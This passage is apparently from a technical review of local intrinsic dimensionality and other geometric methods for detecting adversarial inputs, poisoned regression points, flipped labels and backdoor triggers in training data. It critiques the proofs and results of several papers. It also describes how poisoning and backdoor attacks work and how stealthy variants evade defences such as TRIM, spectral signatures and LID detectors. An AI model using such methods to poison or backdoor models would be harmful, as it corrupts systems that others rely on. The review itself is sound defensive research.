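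The same pattern appeared in photographs. The normal data were 72,000 pictures of 1,000 objects, each from 72 angles, and the outliers were 1,000 pictures of the same objects under markedly different lighting. LIDs were typically below 5 for the normal pictures and between 10 and 20 for the outliers. But in a collection of music clips and another of Amazon reviews, the LIDs of normal examples and outliers overlapped considerably.

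Because normal LIDs vary so much between regions, von Brünken and colleagues scored each point by comparing its LID with those of its neighbours. They multiplied the point's LID by the average of 1/LID over the neighbours, which gives about 1 for a point whose LID is similar to its neighbours'. On a collection of 106,701 news items, this score had an AUC of 99.7%, and 581 of the 720 outliers were among the 720 highest-scoring items.

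On the object photographs, where each cluster has only 72 members, the score got worse as the number of neighbours increased from 50 to 300 and the neighbourhoods came to include points from unrelated clusters.

The way they built the outliers also matters. A normal news item combined five language versions of one article, while an outlier combined five unrelated articles on different topics. The music and review outliers were similar one-off mixtures. These outliers had little reason to resemble one another, so the results are weak evidence about anomalies that come in groups. Anderberg and colleagues describe the link between outliers and high LID as a correlation observed in practice, which is weaker than a general law.

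### Does a larger move guarantee a higher LID?

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to give the link a theoretical basis. In their setup, an attacker moves a clean example from point *a* to point *b*, and a second clean example, *c*, serves as a reference. Let x be the distance from *a* to *c*, and y the distance from *b* to *c*. The length of the move is δx, so δ is its size relative to x.

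Let F_b(r) be the probability that a random example lies within distance r of *b*. If this probability grows as a power of the distance, then

F_b(y) / F_b(δx) = (y/δx)^LID(b)

This is the two-radius formula for dimension, with the distances from *b* to *c* and from *b* to *a* as the two radii. Real data follow the power law only approximately, so Weerasinghe and colleagues add a small positive number, η, to allow for the error. For a large enough data set, and if *b* is closer to *a* than to *c*, they obtain

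ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/δx + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/δx − η)

From these bounds they infer a strong association between the size of the move and LID. As δx grows towards y, the denominators shrink, which on its own would raise both bounds, but the numerator also shrinks because F_b(δx) gets closer to F_b(y).

Suppose examples are spread evenly in three dimensions around *b*, wherever *b* lands, and *c* is at distance 1 from *b*. If the attacker moved the point by 0.1, the larger ball holds 1,000 times as many examples as the smaller one, so LID is ln(1,000)/ln(10) = 3. If the attacker moved it by 0.5, the larger ball holds 8 times as many, and LID is still ln(8)/ln(2) = 3, even though the move is five times as large.

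F_b also depends on where *b* lands. If *b* lands in empty space, few examples are close to it and many are slightly farther away, so LID is high. If it lands in a tight cluster, most of the examples within distance y may already be within δx, so the fraction is small. The bounds convert F_b into LID, but they don't determine what F_b will be after the move, so they don't prove that LID rises with the size of the move. Weerasinghe and colleagues support their inference by noting that F_b(δx) cannot exceed 1, but as F_b(δx) approaches 1, F_b(y) does too, and the numerator goes to zero.

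A second theorem gives a supposedly tighter lower bound for points that move away from *c*, but it fails in a simple case. It replaces y/δx in the denominator with 1/δ, which is smaller when y is greater than x. This makes the fraction larger, possibly too large to be a lower bound. With the same three-dimensional data and x = 1, y = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the supposed bound for a very small η is ln(2.4³)/ln(2), or about 3.8, although the true LID is 3.

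Weerasinghe and colleagues took random samples of 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, picked 50 images from each data set, and moved each one in the direction that most increased a model's error. As δ grew to as much as 2.5, moving the images farther from the data, the average LID estimate and both average bounds increased. A move of 2.5 times the distance to another image is very large, though, and they note that real attackers usually limit their changes to avoid detection.

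Only 5.56% of the moves on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 went towards the reference example. Weerasinghe and colleagues take this as preliminary support for the idea that attacks push examples away from clean data. But random moves would produce similar figures, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from *a* to *c*. For a random move a tenth as long as that line, the chance of ending closer to *c* is about 8% on MNIST and 0.3% on CIFAR-10.

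### How grouping reverses the effect

An anomalous example can have either a very high or a very low LID, as a calculation with just four neighbours shows. The table gives the maximum likelihood estimate, −1 / (mean of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)), for several sets of distances.

| Position of the example | Distances to its four nearest neighbours | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surroundings | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | 3.5 |
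| Isolated | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.00 | 22.6 |
| Isolated, ten times as far away | 9.0, 9.5, 9.8, 10.0 | 22.6 |
| In a tight group of four | 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Deep inside a larger tight group | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10 | 3.5 |

The isolated example has a high LID because all its neighbours are at nearly the same distance. The logarithms of its distance ratios are −0.105, −0.051, −0.020 and 0, with a mean of −0.044. An example in the group of four has three very close neighbours and a fourth far away, so its LID is low. Its logarithms are −3.00, −2.81, −2.53 and 0, with a mean of −2.08. A detector that flags high LID would catch the isolated example but rank the grouped one as safer than an ordinary clean example. If most anomalies were grouped like this, the detector's AUC would fall below 50%.

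LID does not measure how remote an example is, since multiplying every distance by ten leaves the estimate unchanged. A remote example has a high LID only if its neighbours are at similar distances from it. If its neighbours were at distances of 5, 7, 9 and 10, it would score 3.5, like an ordinary example. The k-distance, which is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, would identify it.

The last row is a problem for both high-LID and low-LID detectors. When all the neighbours belong to the same group, the estimate reflects only the shape of that group, so several hundred similar poisoned images could have an ordinary LID if the detector used 20 neighbours. The effect of a small group also fades as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose a clean example has an LID of 10, estimated from 100 neighbours. If an anomalous example has 97 neighbours spaced like those of the clean example and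 three at distances of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 of the neighbourhood's radius, its estimate is about 5.5, which is still low but much less extreme than 0.5.

Estimating LID in small random batches can also reverse the effect. A batch often misses a poisoned image's close companions, which can make the image look isolated. The same image could therefore have a low LID in the full data set and a high LID in a batch.

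Both high and low LID matter in practice. One defence against poisoned points flags examples whose LID is low compared with that of their neighbours, and on some image-text data a rule that flags high LID does worse than chance. Low scores can also indicate an anomaly in density-based methods. Anderberg and colleagues use a ratio between the density around a point and the density around its neighbours, which is close to 1 for ordinary points. They note that a point can be anomalous because its surroundings are unusually sparse or unusually dense, but they developed their method only for the sparse case.

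Backdoored images should behave differently from adversarial ones because of how each is made. An attacker computes an adversarial change separately for each image, and it can be just large enough to carry that image across the model's decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes. A trigger has to work on every image, so it tends to carry images well past the boundary. For this reason, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had to reverse one detector in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*. The detector makes random changes to the model and counts how often the predicted class of an input changes. Adversarial inputs change class more often than normal ones, while inputs with a trigger change less often, so to detect triggers they made larger changes to the model and flagged the inputs whose class stayed the same.

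That detector doesn't use LID, and it screens inputs to a trained model. Still, it shows that a score that detects adversarial examples may need its sign reversed to detect backdoors.

### Manipulation or noise?

Even where manipulation raises LID, ordinary noise might raise it just as much. Ma and colleagues found that random noise left LID almost unchanged at the final layer, but they tested only noise that was no larger than their small adversarial changes. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and harmless sounds over a much wider range of strengths.

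They used 918 short recordings of people reading aloud and two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. At each of 12 layers, each model turns a recording into a series of vectors, one for each short slice of sound. They made two kinds of attack, one designed to distort the model's final representation as much as possible and one designed to make the transcript wrong. For comparison, they added another voice, crowd babble, or Gaussian noise (a steady hiss) to the recordings.

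They set the strength of each change by its signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels (dB), the added sound is as strong as the speech, and at 40 dB its amplitude is a hundredth of the speech's. The table shows how much each change raised the average LID in wav2vec 2.0.

| Change to the recording | 0 dB | 20 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the representation | 10.11 | 2.70 | 0.76 |
| Attack on the transcript | 6.21 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
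| Another person talking | 5.79 | 2.74 | 0.37 |
| Babble | 7.51 | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Loud interference raised LID whether or not it was designed to mislead the model. At four of the five strengths tested, another person talking raised LID more than the attack on the transcript did, and so did babble. But in WavLM, which was trained to handle overlapping speech, both attacks raised LID more than any of the harmless sounds did at every strength. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues conclude that high LID is not unique to attacks.

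LID was also a poor predictor of transcription errors. At 20 dB, another person talking and the attack on the representation raised LID in wav2vec 2.0 by almost the same amount, but the talking increased the word error rate by 10 percentage points and the attack increased it by 51.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers kept the Gaussian noise at a fixed volume and reduced it only when it exceeded the limit, so at the louder settings it was probably weaker than the other sounds. They also chose the number of neighbours separately for each condition, from among the values that gave close to the largest rise in LID. With the number fixed at 50 or 100, the attack on the transcript raised LID in wav2vec 2.0 more than any harmless sound did, at both 0 and 40 dB, so how the attack ranks against the harmless sounds depends partly on the number of neighbours.

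Each vector's neighbours also came from recordings with the same kind of change, whereas in a training set a few altered examples are mixed with many clean ones. The results therefore show how a disturbance affects the geometry of a whole collection, but they are weaker evidence about how one altered recording would look among clean recordings.

The pattern of LID across layers was more informative than its average. As the changes became quieter, the LIDs for harmless sounds returned to normal, while those for the attacks more often stayed high in the early layers. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each recording's 12 LIDs to distinguish attacks from harmless sounds of the same nominal strength. Its AUC was 100% at 0 dB for both models and both attacks, and between 78% and 98% at 40 dB. LID can help separate manipulation from noise, but this classifier learned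 the difference from labelled examples of the attack, which someone cleaning a training set rarely has.

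## Can local dimension find poisoned points and wrong labels?

Researchers at the University of Melbourne have tested LID directly on training data, starting with linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the sale price of a house, from a weighted sum of features. An attacker who adds points with false prices can skew the whole fit.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, scored each training point by its neighbourhood LID ratio, or N-LID:

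N-LID = (mean LID of the point's k nearest neighbours) / (the point's own LID)

A point scores about 1 when its local intrinsic dimension (LID) matches its neighbours' average. In one example, a poisoned point scored 2.89, meaning its LID was about a third of its neighbours' average. Poisoned points generally scored higher than clean ones, though the two groups overlapped.

Von Brünken and colleagues found the opposite for isolated outliers, whose LIDs were higher than their neighbours'. Weerasinghe and colleagues reason that an attacker moves points away from the normal data, which gives them unusual distances to their neighbours, but such distances could either raise or lower LID. One possible explanation for the difference is that the poisoned points were grouped together, which can lower LID. At a poisoning rate of 20%, they could often be one another's neighbours.

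### From a score to a training weight

The defence keeps every point but reduces the influence of suspicious ones. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors. The weighted version multiplies each point's squared error by a weight β between 0 and 1, so an error on a point with a small β adds little to the sum.

Weerasinghe and colleagues calculated β in two ways. The attack-aware version requires the distributions of N-LID among clean points and among poisoned ones. It gives low weight to points whose N-LID is more typical of the poisoned group. The user could get these distributions by simulating an attack or by asking an expert to label some of the data.

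The attack-unaware version only assumes that high scores are suspicious. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes v = 0 and the highest v = 1, and then sets

β = 1 − √(2v − v²)

A point halfway up the scale gets a weight of only 0.13. This formula gives little weight to a lot of clean data, but it worked better than gentler ones on most of the data sets, probably because a linear fit can lose many points without changing much. The formula also gives the highest-scoring point a weight of zero even if nothing is poisoned. In the tests, though, the defended models were about as accurate as the undefended one on unpoisoned data.

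### Results for linear regression

The attack in these tests moves points in the direction that most increases the model's error on held-out data. A stronger form first moves each chosen point's target value to the opposite end of the range. Weerasinghe and colleagues poisoned up to 20% of the points in each of five data sets and compared N-LID with three other methods. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, and it needs the number of clean points as an input. RANSAC fits models to random subsets and keeps the one that fits the most points. Huber regression penalises large errors less heavily than squaring does.

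The table shows how each method changed the average error under the stronger attack, compared with no defence. OMNeT contains simulated radio transmissions, and the model predicts how likely each transmitter is to be hostile.

| Data set | Features | N-LID, attack-unaware | N-LID, attack-aware | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | −66.8% | −87.3% | −38.1% | +53.3% | +99.8% |
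| Loan | 88 | −12.2% | −7.5% | −1.6% | +33.4% | +22.2% |
| OMNeT | 111 | +0.3% | −20.5% | +31.8% | +20.4% | +28.6% |
| Grid | 12 | −2.8% | −4.3% | −6.7% | −5.9% | −7.2% |
| Machine | 6 | −76.1% | −80.6% | −86.2% | −70.2% | −35.6% |

N-LID did best on the three data sets with many features, although its attack-unaware version did not help on OMNeT. N-LID's lead over TRIM on House depended on the attack. Under the weaker form of the attack, TRIM reduced the error by 70.4%, while attack-unaware N-LID reduced it by 67.7%.

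Other methods performed best on Grid and Machine. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that LID can vary only a little when there are few features, so clean and poisoned points get similar values. This explanation fits Grid better than Machine, where N-LID still removed more than three quarters of the error. On Grid, no method reduced the error by more than 7.2%, so the poisoning may have done little damage.

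TRIM's results here are worse than in its original tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the original code listed all the clean points first and used them for TRIM's first fit, so they shuffled the data to remove this advantage. In their own tests, they tuned each learning algorithm on clean data, which a real defender may lack.

### BIG-LID and the change of direction

Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues turned to nonlinear regression in 2021 with *Closing the BIG-LID*. Their defence, BIG-LID, treats high LID as suspicious, whereas N-LID treats a relatively low LID as suspicious. It works in rounds:

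1. Train a model on all the data and measure how much a small change to each training point would alter the error on a separate validation set. Keep the most influential points.
2. Fit two bell curves to the logarithms of these points' LIDs. Mark a point as suspected if it probably belongs to the curve with the higher values.
3. Give every suspected point the same low weight, retrain, and return to the first step, skipping points that are already suspected. After the last round, use the model with the lowest validation error.

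The first step is there because poisoned points are rare. If they make up 10% of the data, the second bell curve is hard to find among the clean points. Poisoned points tend to be influential, so the two groups are closer in size among the influential points.

Differences between the attacks may explain the change of direction. The nonlinear attack can move each point only a short distance, so poisoned points may stay scattered among clean ones. In the linear attack, target values start at the extremes, which could bring poisoned points together. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to suspect points with high or low LID.

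With 10% of the data poisoned, the error of an undefended model rose by 24.4% on house prices, 28.8% on heart disease data and 7.4% on appliance energy use. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the house and appliance data at poisoning rates of up to 6%. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defence in most of these tests. BIG-LID also marked some clean points as suspect. Deleting all suspected points increased the error overall, so BIG-LID reduces their weight instead.

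Weerasinghe and colleagues then designed an attack that tries to keep the LIDs of its poisoned points low. It increased the error by less than 1% on all three data sets, which suggests that an attacker must give up most of the damage to avoid detection. But the increase could also be small because the attack searched poorly for its points. It improves them in small steps, and each step relies on a list of a point's nearest neighbours that may soon be out of date as the point moves.

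More recent attacks focus more on avoiding detection. The one in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) keeps poisoned points close to what a clean model would predict, which reduces the damage but also the risk of detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested it against TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for outliers in the points' effects on training. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defended models did worse than undefended ones. These results bear on LID only indirectly, but the paper also argues that BIG-LID's theoretical guarantees rest on assumptions that usually fail when attackers try to hide. Its alternative, BayesClean, assesses points by how uncertain a Bayesian model's predictions are around them, and it doesn't require the poisoning rate.

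### Flipped labels and support vector machines

Flipping a label doesn't move the point, so an LID calculated from the features alone stays the same. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore brought labels into the calculation. They worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin, and defined three versions of LID:

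- **In-class LID** uses only neighbours with the same label as the point.
- **Out-class LID** uses only neighbours with the other label.
- **Cross-class LID** is the in-class LID divided by the out-class LID.

If someone relabels a picture of a cat as a dog, its in-class neighbours become dogs and its out-class neighbours become cats. Both sets of distances change, so the ratio can reveal the wrong label even though the picture is the same.

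SVMs often separate classes by implicitly mapping the data into a space with more dimensions. To measure LID there, Weerasinghe and colleagues replaced the ordinary distance Δ with

t = exp(γΔ²) − 1

where γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. They call the result K-LID and show that

LID = K-LID × 2γΔ²·exp(γΔ²) / (exp(γΔ²) − 1)

For very close neighbours, the factor multiplying K-LID is 2, so K-LID is half the ordinary LID and ranks points in the same order. The factor grows with distance. When γΔ² is 2, it is about 4.6, so a point with an LID of 10 has a K-LID of about 2.2 instead of 5. K-LID therefore depends on both dimension and distance to the neighbours, and some of its success may come from distance.

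As with N-LID, the scores become training weights. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which labels to flip on six data sets, with up to 30% of labels flipped. K-LID reduced the average error in all 30 combinations and was the best method in 21. Under an attack designed to tilt the boundary as far as possible, it reduced the error on handwritten digits from 17.1% to 6.6%. On OMNeT it reduced the error only from 42.8% to 37.7%, while least-squares SVM, an older variant that spreads influence more evenly over the training points, reduced it to 22.8%.

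The gains were smaller when the attacker altered features instead of labels. K-LID was the best method in 9 of 18 tests, and on OMNeT it was slightly worse than no defence under two of the three attacks. Ordinary LID sometimes did worse than no defence even against flipped labels. When 30% of labels were flipped, clean and flipped points had such similar K-LIDs that most points got the same low weight. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that flipped points had other flipped points among their neighbours.

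These results are probably close to the best K-LID can do. The researchers used the K-LID distributions of clean and attacked points to set the weights, and chose γ to make those distributions as different as possible. A real defender would have to estimate the distributions, for instance by simulating an attack.

In a distributed version, five radio listeners each trained on their own data and exchanged only the points that defined their boundaries. This reduced the data they sent by 44% and lowered accuracy by about 3%. Accuracy probably fell partly because each listener had only about 70 training examples, too few for a stable LID estimate.

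### How dimension changes as a network learns wrong labels

Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their training data first and memorise wrong labels later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this pattern in simple networks. With 20% of labels wrong, the network predicted the correct class for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes through the data (epochs). It began memorising the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs it predicted their wrong labels for at least 96% of these examples.

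Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a matching change in LID when they trained a network on CIFAR-10. With clean labels, the average LID of the network's representations fell and then levelled off. With 40% of labels wrong, it fell and then rose as accuracy on test images declined. They suggest that training pulls a mislabelled image towards the class it was wrongly assigned, where it's an outlier and raises the dimension around it.

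However, they measured this rise on 1,280 test images that were not used in training, so it shows a change in the representation as a whole and is only indirect evidence that mislabelled examples have higher LIDs. The rise may also depend on how the network is trained. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) associates it with poorly regularised networks, which have too little to discourage memorisation. The absence of a rise is therefore weak evidence that the labels are clean.

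Ma and colleagues used the rise as a warning. When the average LID goes more than two standard deviations above its recent mean, their method returns the network to its state one epoch earlier. From then on, it trains on a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction. The share given to the original label is

α = exp(−(i/T) × LIDᵢ / lowest earlier LID)

where i is the current epoch and T is the total number of epochs. Halfway through training, α is 0.61 if LID is at its earlier minimum and 0.55 if it is 20% higher. Once the mixing has started, α therefore depends more on how long training has run than on LID.

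The method worked well compared with the alternatives of its time. With 60% of labels wrong on SVHN (house numbers), its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training and 62.6% for the best alternative method. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, it beat the best alternative by only half a percentage point. But α is the same for every example, so the method reduces the harm from wrong labels without identifying which labels are wrong.

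### Scoring individual labels

In *CoLafier*, Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner (2024) gave each example its own LID score. They trained a network that combines an image and its label into one representation. The network could copy the label, so they also paired each image with a different label chosen at random and trained the network to predict the original one, which forces it to use the image. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled examples tended to have higher LIDs in the combined representation, whether the errors were random or depended on the image.

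CoLafier calculates the local intrinsic dimension (LID) for two altered copies of each image. If both LIDs are low, the label gets full weight in training. If both are high, the method treats the label as probably wrong and may replace it with the prediction of a second network that takes only the image as input.

CoLafier's average accuracy across four kinds of artificial label error was 92.0%, against 91.7% for the best rival. Its lead was larger for some real mistakes by human annotators. When about 40% of their labels were wrong, its accuracy was 92.7%, against 91.7% for the next best method. It's unclear how much of this is due to LID, because Zhang and colleagues tested versions without other parts of the system but none without LID scores. In one test, using one copy of each image instead of two lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 84.3%.

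Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured the dimension of gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit its label better, so it depends on both the image and the label. They considered the gradients of many examples together and calculated the share of the total variation, pₖ, that lies in each of their main directions. The effective rank is then

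exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. On CIFAR images, the effective rank rose while the network was memorising wrong labels and fell afterwards. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of labels wrong.

Bathula and Joshi scored each example by removing it and measuring how much the effective rank fell. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 highest-scoring examples were mislabelled, depending on the network and data set. About half of all labels in these tests were wrong, so choosing examples at random would give about 50%. Difficulty does not seem to explain the result, because correctly labelled images that were hard for the network typically scored near zero.

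In one run, 97 of the 100 top-ranked examples were mislabelled, but more than 900 other mislabelled examples ranked lower, so checking only the top 100 would have missed most of the errors. The signal also weakens once the network has memorised the labels, and Bathula and Joshi identified when it was strongest only after training had finished. A user would have to save the network at many stages and go back to the right one.

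Other recent methods use geometry without LID. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) compresses a network's representations, fits a Gaussian model to them, and flags outliers as probable label errors. *FedSIR* (2026) is for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It compares the main directions of variation within each class to find participants with many wrong labels, then uses the cleaner participants' data to correct those labels. *FedRG* (2026) also uses geometry to deal with wrong labels in federated learning. It argues that the usual method, which trusts examples the network fits well, keeps errors the network has memorised and discards correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

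Much simpler scores are accurate if taken early enough in training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertain a network's predictions are during training. On medical images, predictions for correctly labelled examples steadily became more certain, while those for mislabelled ones stayed relatively uncertain. *LiLAW* (2025) compares several scores on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with half the labels wrong. AUM, the average gap between the network's score for the given label and its highest score for any other label, had an AUC of 96.8% at epoch 3 and 96.4% at epoch 10. Over the same period, the AUC of EL2N, which is based on the size of the network's error on each example, fell from 91.8% to 75.7%.

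## Can geometry find backdoored images in labelled training sets?

Backdoored images usually share a trigger, whereas mislabelled images often have little in common. A network that has learned the backdoor responds similarly to the trigger each time, so the representations of the poisoned images tend to shift in the same direction. The simplest geometric detectors look for this shift without estimating dimension, so they are a useful baseline for methods that use LID.

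### A shared shift within a class

The method of Tran and colleagues, called spectral signatures, first trains a network on the whole data set, including any poisons. Within each class, it finds the direction v along which the representations vary most, and gives each image the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

where h is the image's representation and h̄ is the class average. A high score means that the image is far from the average along that direction. The method deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

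The user has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed at about 92–93%. In 14 of the 16 main tests, ten or fewer of the 250 or 500 poisoned images remained in the training set. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

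A class with a lot of natural variety could hide the shift, so Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests.

They also proved that the score separates the clean and poisoned groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ if 1% is. Rarer poisons add less to the total variance, so they need a larger shift to determine v. The method may still work when the averages are closer together.

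### When the shift is hidden

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral signatures defence can make an attack more successful. With 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 63% without any defence and 83% after cleaning. The method had deleted clean images and left poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class. The poisoned images were shifted away from the clean ones, but in a direction along which clean images vary little.

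Suppose clean images have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. An attacker poisons 5% of the class, which shifts those images by 5 along the second direction. This raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.2, so v still points along the first direction and the score misses the poisoned images. Whitening solves this by rescaling the data so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. The second direction then has the largest variance, about 2.2.

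The defender doesn't know how the clean images vary. An estimate from the whole class would include the poisons, so whitening with it would flatten their direction along with the others. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small share of bad points. In the test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 124 of them, compared with 51 when it used an ordinary estimate of the variation and none without whitening.

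Each representation has 4,096 coordinates, but each class has only about 5,000 images, which is too few for a reliable robust estimate in every direction. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to the k directions of greatest variation. The best k depends on the attack. One attack needed a k of at most 55, and another needed at least 85.

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each image the score

h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

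Here h̃ is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened representations, I is the identity matrix, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The score gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more than clean data should. The direction with the largest excess counts about 55 times as much as a direction with no excess. SPECTRE also uses the average score to choose k and identify the target class. It identified the class correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

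After cleaning with SPECTRE and retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.4% in all tests with pixel triggers or faint stripes. Spectral signatures left it above 86% in every test with stripes. But SPECTRE still needs the share of poisoned examples as an input, and it did much worse in some later comparisons by other researchers.

### LID detectors for triggered inputs

Neither of these methods uses the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around an image. Jin and colleagues tested whether LID could detect backdoor triggers by reusing the detector that Ma and colleagues had built for adversarial examples. At several of the last layers, they estimated each input's LID from its distances to clean images of the class the model predicted. They also tested kernel density, which measures how close the input is to clean images of that class at the last hidden layer.

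The table gives the AUCs.

| Images and trigger | LID, adversarial inputs | LID, triggered inputs | Kernel density, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 92.5% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 90.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Faces, small square | 82.9% | 87.7% | 99.6% |
| Faces, pattern across the image | 85.1% | 75.9% | 70.9% |

LID detected triggered inputs better than adversarial ones in three of the four cases. Kernel density did at least as well as LID in those three cases. A simple distance measure may therefore be enough to detect a triggered input that lies far from the clean images of its predicted class.

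These detectors screen inputs to a finished model, and the comparison used only clean neighbours, so triggered inputs could not form groups. In a poisoned training set they can, and this grouping can lower their LID.

### Training on images with low LID

*COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) used LID on the training set itself. The method trains a network once and tries to keep it from learning the backdoor. Before each epoch, it selects a coreset, a small subset meant to represent the full data, and trains only on that.

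COLLIDER selects the coreset partly by the images' gradients. Early in training, clean images have similar gradients, while those of poisoned images are more scattered. This difference fades after the first few epochs, so COLLIDER then adds LID:

1. For the first 30 or 50 epochs, choose images from each class whose gradients are close to those of as many other images as possible.
2. After that, estimate each image's LID from neighbours in the same class, using small batches. Average the estimates over several epochs to make them steadier.
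3. Permanently delete the images with the highest average LIDs.
4. Choose a new coreset from the remaining images, with a penalty for high LID, and train on it for one epoch. Then return to step 2.

The coreset S is the set of images, up to a fixed size, that minimises

Σᵢ min over j in S of [dᵢⱼ + λ·LID(xⱼ)]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of images i and j, and λ sets the importance of LID. Each image i in the class picks the image j in the coreset that represents it most cheaply. An image with a high LID is an expensive representative, so the method tends to leave it out. Finding the best coreset exactly would take too long, so COLLIDER builds one greedily and approximates the gradients from the network's last layer.

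To save time, COLLIDER estimates LID from the output scores the network has already computed. On CIFAR-10, each image has ten scores, one for each class. In all three main attacks, poisoned images tended to have higher LIDs than clean ones, and only poisoned images had the very highest LIDs. The gap was smaller for the label-consistent attack, which makes correctly labelled images harder to classify and then adds a faint trigger.

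The small batches may help explain why poisoned images had high LIDs even though they shared a trigger. Only a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so each batch contained few poisoned images.

The table shows accuracy on clean test images, followed by the attack success rate. BadNets is the original patch attack. The first two tests used CIFAR-10, and the third added stripes to house numbers from SVHN.

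| Method | BadNets | Label-consistent | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2% / 99.98% | 92.5% / 100% | 95.8% / 77.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 92.1% / 1.2% | 92.2% / 0.5% | 95.4% / 77.3% |
| SPECTRE | 91.3% / 98.2% | 91.8% / 0.5% | 95.4% / 8.5% |
| Gradients alone | 84.9% / 74.9% | 83.9% / 7.8% | 92.3% / 24.3% |
| COLLIDER | 80.7% / 4.8% | 82.1% / 5.2% | 89.7% / 6.2% |

COLLIDER reduced the attack success rate to about 5–6% in all three tests, while spectral signatures failed on stripes and SPECTRE failed on BadNets. SPECTRE's failure is surprising because Hayase and colleagues had reported near-perfect results against a similar attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

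COLLIDER's main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, which fell by 11.5 percentage points in the BadNets test, from 92.2% to 80.7%. Training on a coreset accounts for 7.3 points of the drop, and adding LID accounts for the other 4.2. The coreset contained 30% of each class, although only 10% of one class was poisoned, so nearly all the images that COLLIDER left out were clean. Where spectral signatures worked, they removed the backdoor more completely and with almost no loss of accuracy.

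The methods also used different amounts of training, which Dolatabadi and colleagues say makes the comparison unfair. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE each train a network twice. On BadNets, COLLIDER took 63 minutes and spectral signatures took 85. Someone who can spare the extra 22 minutes may prefer to train twice, unless they suspect an attack that COLLIDER handles better.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from LID. With gradients alone, the attack success rate on BadNets averaged 74.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34.6 points. Adding LID made the defence much more reliable. On the label-consistent attack, however, the improvement from 7.8% to 5.2% was well within the variation between runs. The full method also deletes images permanently, whereas the gradient version can choose from all the images in every epoch. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test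 permanent deletion with a different score, so some of the benefit may come from the deletion itself.

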